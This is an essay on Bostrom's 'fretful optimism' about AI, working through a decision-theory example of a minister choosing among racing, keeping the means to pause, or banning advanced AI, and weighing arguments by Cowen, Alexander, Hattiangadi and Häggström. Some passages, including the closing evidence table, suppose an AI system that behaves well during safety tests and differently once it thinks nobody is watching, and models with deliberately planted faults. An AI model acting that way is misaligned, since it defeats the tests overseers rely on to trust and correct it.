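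Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, expressed the same belief to Canadian parliamentarians. "Nobody has a crystal ball," he said, according to openparliament.ca, and he called some scenarios "fantastically good" and others terrible. Few people would call Bengio an optimist, so if Bostrom is one, something other than this belief must distinguish them.

Philosophers distinguish hope from optimism. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard account, to hope for something is to want it and believe it possible. Optimism requires more, such as thinking the outcome likely or giving it better odds than others do on the same evidence. A 2020 review for the John Templeton Foundation makes a similar distinction, in which optimism implies confidence in success and hope does not. A patient with a one in fifty chance of recovery can hope to recover, but it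 would be odd for her to feel optimistic.

Hope also goes naturally with fear. Someone who is afraid of never finding love presumably hopes to find it. But wanting something and thinking it possible may not be enough for hope. Two patients can have the same wish and the same odds, yet one hopes while the other despairs. Many philosophers therefore add that a hopeful person engages emotionally with the outcome in some further way.

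Bostrom said that the ball on the beam could fall either way, so "fretful hope" describes his attitude better than "fretful optimism". He might still count as an optimist in the encyclopedia's second sense, since he considers good outcomes more likely than Yudkowsky does. But most people will take "optimist" to imply a forecast, and someone who can't put odds on the future can hope without making one.

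### Three policies and two possible worlds

Suppose a minister has to choose an AI policy without knowing whether alignment will be easy or hard. If it is easy, ordinary engineering will keep powerful systems under control. She can let companies race, let them proceed while she builds the means to pause them, or ban advanced AI. The scores she gives each result are invented for this example, and run from 0 for extinction to 100 for the best future she can imagine.

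| Policy | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Proceed with the means to pause | 85 | 20 | 15 |
| Ban | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The middle policy loses 15 points if alignment is easy, because inspections cause delays and some people die waiting for cures. If alignment is hard, she can stop the companies, but only late and with great losses. A ban leaves the world much as it is in either case.

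Without odds, she can't compare the policies' average results. If she looks only at the worst result of each policy, she will choose the ban, because 30 is better than 20 or 0. Decision theorists call this rule maximin. If she looks only at the best results, a rule called maximax, she will choose the race.

Her third option is to minimise her largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what she gets and what the best policy would have given her in the same circumstances. If alignment is easy, racing is best, so her regret is 15 points under the middle policy and 70 under the ban. If alignment is hard, the ban is best, so her regret is 30 points under the race and 10 under the middle policy. The table shows the largest regret for each policy, which is smallest for the middle policy.

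She could also follow a rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and treat the two possibilities as equally likely. The race then averages 50, the middle policy 52.5 and the ban 30. The minister might reasonably choose any of the three policies depending on the rule she follows, even with the same ignorance and the same payoffs.

Nobody has found a rule that settles how to choose without odds. The mathematician John Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared such rules by the general conditions they satisfy. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proved that no rule can satisfy five conditions at once, though each looks reasonable.

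Laplace's rule fails when someone divides up the possibilities differently. Suppose the minister splits "alignment is easy" into "today's methods will work" and "a better method will turn up soon". She now gives each of the three possibilities a probability of one third. The race averages about 67 and the middle policy about 63, so she switches to racing, although she has learned nothing about AI. Gustafsson's result means that any rule that avoids this problem must break one of the other four conditions.

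Minimising the largest regret has a different fault, which is that adding an option the minister would never take can change her choice among the others. Suppose an adviser proposes a plan even more reckless than the race, worth 200 points if alignment is easy and minus 100, a fate worse than extinction, if it is hard. The minister's largest regret under the new plan would be 130, so she rejects it. But the plan's possible 200 points raise the largest regret for the middle policy to 115 and for the race to only 100, so she switches to the race.

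The middle policy ranks first or second under all four of these rules in the original example, but this depends on the payoffs, and a critic could easily choose others.

### Optimistic by temper or by belief?

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between looking at the best case and looking at the worst. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew explains it in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). The minister picks a weight w between 0 and 1 for the best case, gives the remainder to the worst, and chooses the policy with the highest score:

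score = w × best result + (1 − w) × worst result.

The race scores 100w, the middle policy 20 + 65w and the ban 30. The middle policy beats the ban when w is above about 0.15 and beats the race when w is below about 0.57, so the minister only needs to judge whether her weight falls in that range.

In *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), Pettigrew points out a weakness in Hurwicz's rule. Two options with the same best and worst results always tie, even if one is better in every case in between. If the minister added a third possibility, that alignment is fairly hard but manageable, the rule might ignore how her policies would do in it. Pettigrew's own version gives every result a weight according to its rank.

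In the example, w behaves exactly like a probability. If the minister thought alignment had a chance p of being easy, the average results would be 100p, 20 + 65p and 30, which are the same expressions with p in place of w. If she chooses the middle policy, we can't tell from her choice whether she believes alignment has a 40 percent chance of being easy, or has no idea and gives the best case a weight of 0.4 because of her temperament.

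Knight had already distinguished the confidence people feel in their judgement from their attitude to taking chances, and noted that some people "want to be sure" while others seem to prefer uncertainty. A fretful optimist who says she has no forecast may therefore act just like someone who has one. This is one reason people keep asking Bostrom for a number.

We could tell the two apart by giving the minister a different kind of choice. None of her current policies does better when alignment is hard, so the best case is always that alignment is easy. Suppose she can also fund one of two research programmes. The first is worth 100 points if alignment is easy and nothing if it is hard, and the second is the reverse. If she believes alignment has a 40 percent chance of being easy, she will value the first at 40 and the second at 60. If 0.4 is only her weight on the best case, she will value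 both at 40. To find out whether an optimist is making a forecast, we could therefore ask how much she would spend on preparations that help only if things go badly.

### How good does the pause have to be?

The case for the middle policy depends heavily on the 20 points it earns if alignment is hard. Suppose that, when the time comes, the companies ignore the minister or a foreign rival carries on. The policy is then worth 85 or 0, while racing is worth 100 or 0. The race is never worse and sometimes better, so she has no reason to prefer the middle policy. (Maximin and minimax regret both treat the two as tied, which is one of the faults that Gustafsson lists.)

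Her real choice would then be between the race and the ban, and the ban wins if she gives the best case a weight below 0.30. If extinction also deprives future generations of their lives, she might score it at minus 1,000 instead of 0. Racing would then beat the ban only if her weight on the best case were above about 0.94.

A pause that works only some of the time can still be worth having. If she treats the two possibilities as equally likely, and the pause is worth 20 when it works and nothing when it fails, it must work at least three-quarters of the time for the middle policy to match the race.

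The size of the loss matters as much as the reliability. With the payoffs in the table, someone who thinks alignment has only a 10 percent chance of being hard should race, because a 15-point loss is too much for protection she will probably not need. If the means to pause reduced her payoff by only 2 points, she should narrowly prefer to have them. Preparations that involve only a small loss, such as training inspectors and tracking chips, could therefore suit people who disagree widely about the danger.

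Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, says that decision theorists usually start from a finished table like the minister's, while researchers who advise water boards and city planners put much of their effort into deciding what belongs in it. He describes a study of Boston's water supply in which the analysts started with the existing reservoirs rather than a climate forecast. They set a target of meeting demand in full with 95 percent reliability, then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would cause the system to miss it. This gave climate scientists a much narrower question to answer.

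The minister could treat her pause the same way and ask what would make it fail. A rival might be only weeks behind, a company might train a system on chips that inspectors don't know about, or a system might behave well during tests and badly afterwards. Experts who can't agree on p(doom) may still be able to tell her how long the tests take or how easily somebody could hide a data centre. The forum post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* suggests going further by having software generate thousands of scenarios and looking for policies that do well in almost all of them.

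Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, offer American officials something close to the minister's middle policy. They want the government to put avoiding strategic disaster first and keep as many long-term options open as it can, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A pause can be one of those options only if somebody prepares it beforehand.

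### Cowen's plunge

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen also starts from ignorance, but he concludes that "we should take the plunge" with AI. He argues that nobody in the early days of printing foresaw its effects, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He distrusts long arguments for doom partly because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a complicated society will hold together. He adds that the stable period most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so keeping things as they are is not an option.

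Scott Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, criticizes the reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If a hundred-mile-long alien starship approached Earth, he says, nobody would be reassured by how hard its effects were to predict. There is also no obvious historical base rate. A hundred major inventions have not killed everyone, but by Alexander's count more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times. Listing a hundred possible outcomes doesn't make each of them 1 percent likely.

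Alexander advises giving a 50 percent probability to any statement you are totally uncertain about. This is Laplace's rule, and it has the same problem, that the probability depends on how people divide up the possibilities. But Alexander is right that "a distant possibility" is an estimate too, and that Cowen should defend it.

Cowen's claim that the world can't stand still is a stronger argument than his agnosticism. If he is right, the ban in the minister's table is worth less than 30, because a world without advanced AI will face other upheavals and won't have AI to help with them. If the ban is worth 15, even a minister who looks only at worst cases would reject it, but she would choose the middle policy, worth 20, over the race. So Cowen's claim is a reason to go ahead in some form, but not to give up the means to pause.

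Another reason Cowen gives is that he doesn't think "any international cooperation options are on the table". If true, this would greatly weaken the middle policy, but it is also a confident prediction about governments from someone who recommends agnosticism about the future. *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* accepts that the plunge is already happening and asks what sensible things people can do as it happens. Cowen might agree with some of the answers, since he supports alignment work and has helped fund it.

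### Precaution

The precautionary principle, at least in its strong form, would lead the minister in the opposite direction from Cowen. Under the mild version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, they should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. For AI, this would support paying for a pause button. A fretful optimist could accept that, and so could many accelerationists if the button were cheap.

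Stronger versions forbid a new technology until its makers show that it is safe. For AI that would probably mean a long ban, which maximin also recommends. But a ban may have a terrible worst case of its own, such as an engineered pandemic that superintelligence could have prevented. Nobody has shown that doing without superintelligence is safe either. A principle that requires proof of safety for every option may therefore rule out everything the minister could do.

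Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) object to worst-case thinking for another reason. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They say that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. They want less attention to the greatest possible harm and more to how companies and institutions use AI now. Their complaint about weak evidence is reasonable, but the size of a possible harm still matters when the evidence is poor. People rightly inspect nuclear power stations more often than windmills because an accident there could do more harm.

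### Hattiangadi and Häggström

In November 2026 two researchers at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm disagreed publicly about whether ignorance is a reason not to worry. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi had argued in a video that claims of AI becoming smarter than people by 2030 are "completely baseless". Those claims depend on machines learning to build smarter machines, and nobody can say exactly which operations that would take. If people knew, she said, they would already have done it. She concluded there is "no rational basis for concern".

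The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes Hattiangadi at length and replies that her argument proves too much. Nothing in it is specific to AI, so it would apply to every technology not yet built. Economists would have no rational basis for forecasting growth either, because they expect much of it to come from future inventions. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Häggström says that, by Hattiangadi's reasoning, Szilard and Einstein would still have had no rational basis for warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939.

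Häggström is right that not knowing how to build something is weak evidence that nobody will build it soon. His examples demonstrate this, but not that superintelligence is near, since people have also speculated about many machines that never arrived.

The argument has a further problem in the case of AI, because people can evidently build a machine that does something they don't know how to do themselves. Developers train a model without writing down the operations it will use, and nobody could have told the AI systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 which steps to take.

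Häggström also notes that Hattiangadi's conclusion could mean either that the probability is tiny or that people should ignore the possibility whatever its probability is. The second reading would amount to the minister deleting a column from her table because she can't give it a probability, and none of the rules for choosing without odds allows that.

Nobody should treat 2030 as an established date, and to that extent Hattiangadi is right. But the failure of her broader argument is not enough to support Häggström's own policy. Häggström (2026) reports in *Porträtterad i Morgenbladet* that the Norwegian newspaper ran its profile of him under a headline saying that AI companies are playing Russian roulette with humanity and that "we must brake". To justify braking under uncertainty, he has to argue that the possible losses are very large and that people may not get a second chance. He does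 argue that there may be no second chance, which is the fourth premise of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

### Does the stance fit any policy?

Cowen, Hattiangadi and Häggström all stress how hard the future is to predict, yet Cowen wants to plunge ahead, Hattiangadi sees no cause for concern and Häggström wants to slow down. A critic could fairly say that fretful optimism gives no advice, because "it might go wonderfully or terribly" is compatible with all three positions.

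An engineer who works on the largest models and a protester outside her office can both believe that very good and very bad outcomes are real possibilities, and both can feel excited and afraid. If this is all Bostrom means by "fretful optimism", he is describing his state of mind and leaving open the question of what to do, as he is entitled to.

Someone who holds the reconstructed policy can't oppose every inspection, chip register and agreement that a pause would need, or insist on a permanent ban whatever safety research finds. But the policy doesn't settle how quickly companies should move in the meantime, and two people who hold it could easily disagree by several years. It also depends on facts about the pause, so someone who became convinced that no pause could work might have to join the campaign for a ban.

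### Does it excuse going ahead?

A more hostile critic might say that people fret about AI instead of stopping work on it. A chief executive can tell interviewers that he lies awake worrying, then return to the office and train a larger model. He can worry without giving anything up, and his worry may even reassure the public that somebody responsible is in charge.

The minister's table helps somewhat in judging the executive. If he has no working means to pause, his policy is worth 85 or 0, and he is racing despite his added procedures. The relevant evidence is what he has given up, for example by letting an outside body halt his training runs or by delaying a profitable model because it failed a test. An executive who has done neither may be sincere about his fear, but he isn't following the middle policy.

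This doesn't fully answer the critic. The executive can say he would pause if his rivals did, and perhaps he would. He can also say he puts enough weight on the best case to justify racing, and then the objection is to his judgement rather than his hypocrisy. But in that case he should call himself an accelerationist and defend that position.

### What should make someone fret more, or less?

The last objection is that no evidence could count against the stance. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for not offering a theory that anyone could test against data. That criticism applies at least as well to fretful optimism. A fretful optimist can emphasise her optimism after a good year and her fretting after a bad one, so no event short of the end of the world will prove her wrong.

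She can reduce this problem by writing down beforehand what would change her mind. One of the methods that Helgeson discusses, adaptive policymaking, works in this way: planners choose what to monitor and decide in advance which results will make them change course. A person who can't give odds can still say in which direction a piece of evidence would move her. Her list might look like this:

| What she watches | She frets more if | She frets less if |
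|---|---|---|
| Hidden faults | A system passes its safety tests, then behaves differently when it thinks nobody is testing it | Independent teams keep finding faults that others have deliberately planted in models |
| Promises | A company releases a model that failed a test it had promised to respect | Companies delay models at real cost after failed tests |
| Time to react | The leading developer's lead becomes shorter than its tests take | Tests become faster, or rivals agree to wait for them |
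| Surprises | New models have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted | Evaluators correctly predict such abilities before each release |
| The pause itself | Inspectors fail to find a training run that somebody hid as an exercise | Two countries stop training for a month, and each can confirm that the other did |

Each entry in one column needs a counterpart in the other. If she would feel safer after inspectors found the hidden training run, she has to worry more if they miss it. Otherwise the exercise can only reassure her, and she has no reason to run it.

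She should treat her hopes the same way. If she expects AI to cure diseases, she should say roughly when she expects the first treatments to pass clinical trials, and lower her estimate of the benefits if they keep failing. A smaller best case would also make the race less attractive.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would have been a good test. Afterwards, optimists and pessimists could each interpret it to suit what they already thought. But someone who had written in June that such an attack would make her want a slower pace would have had to call for that in August.
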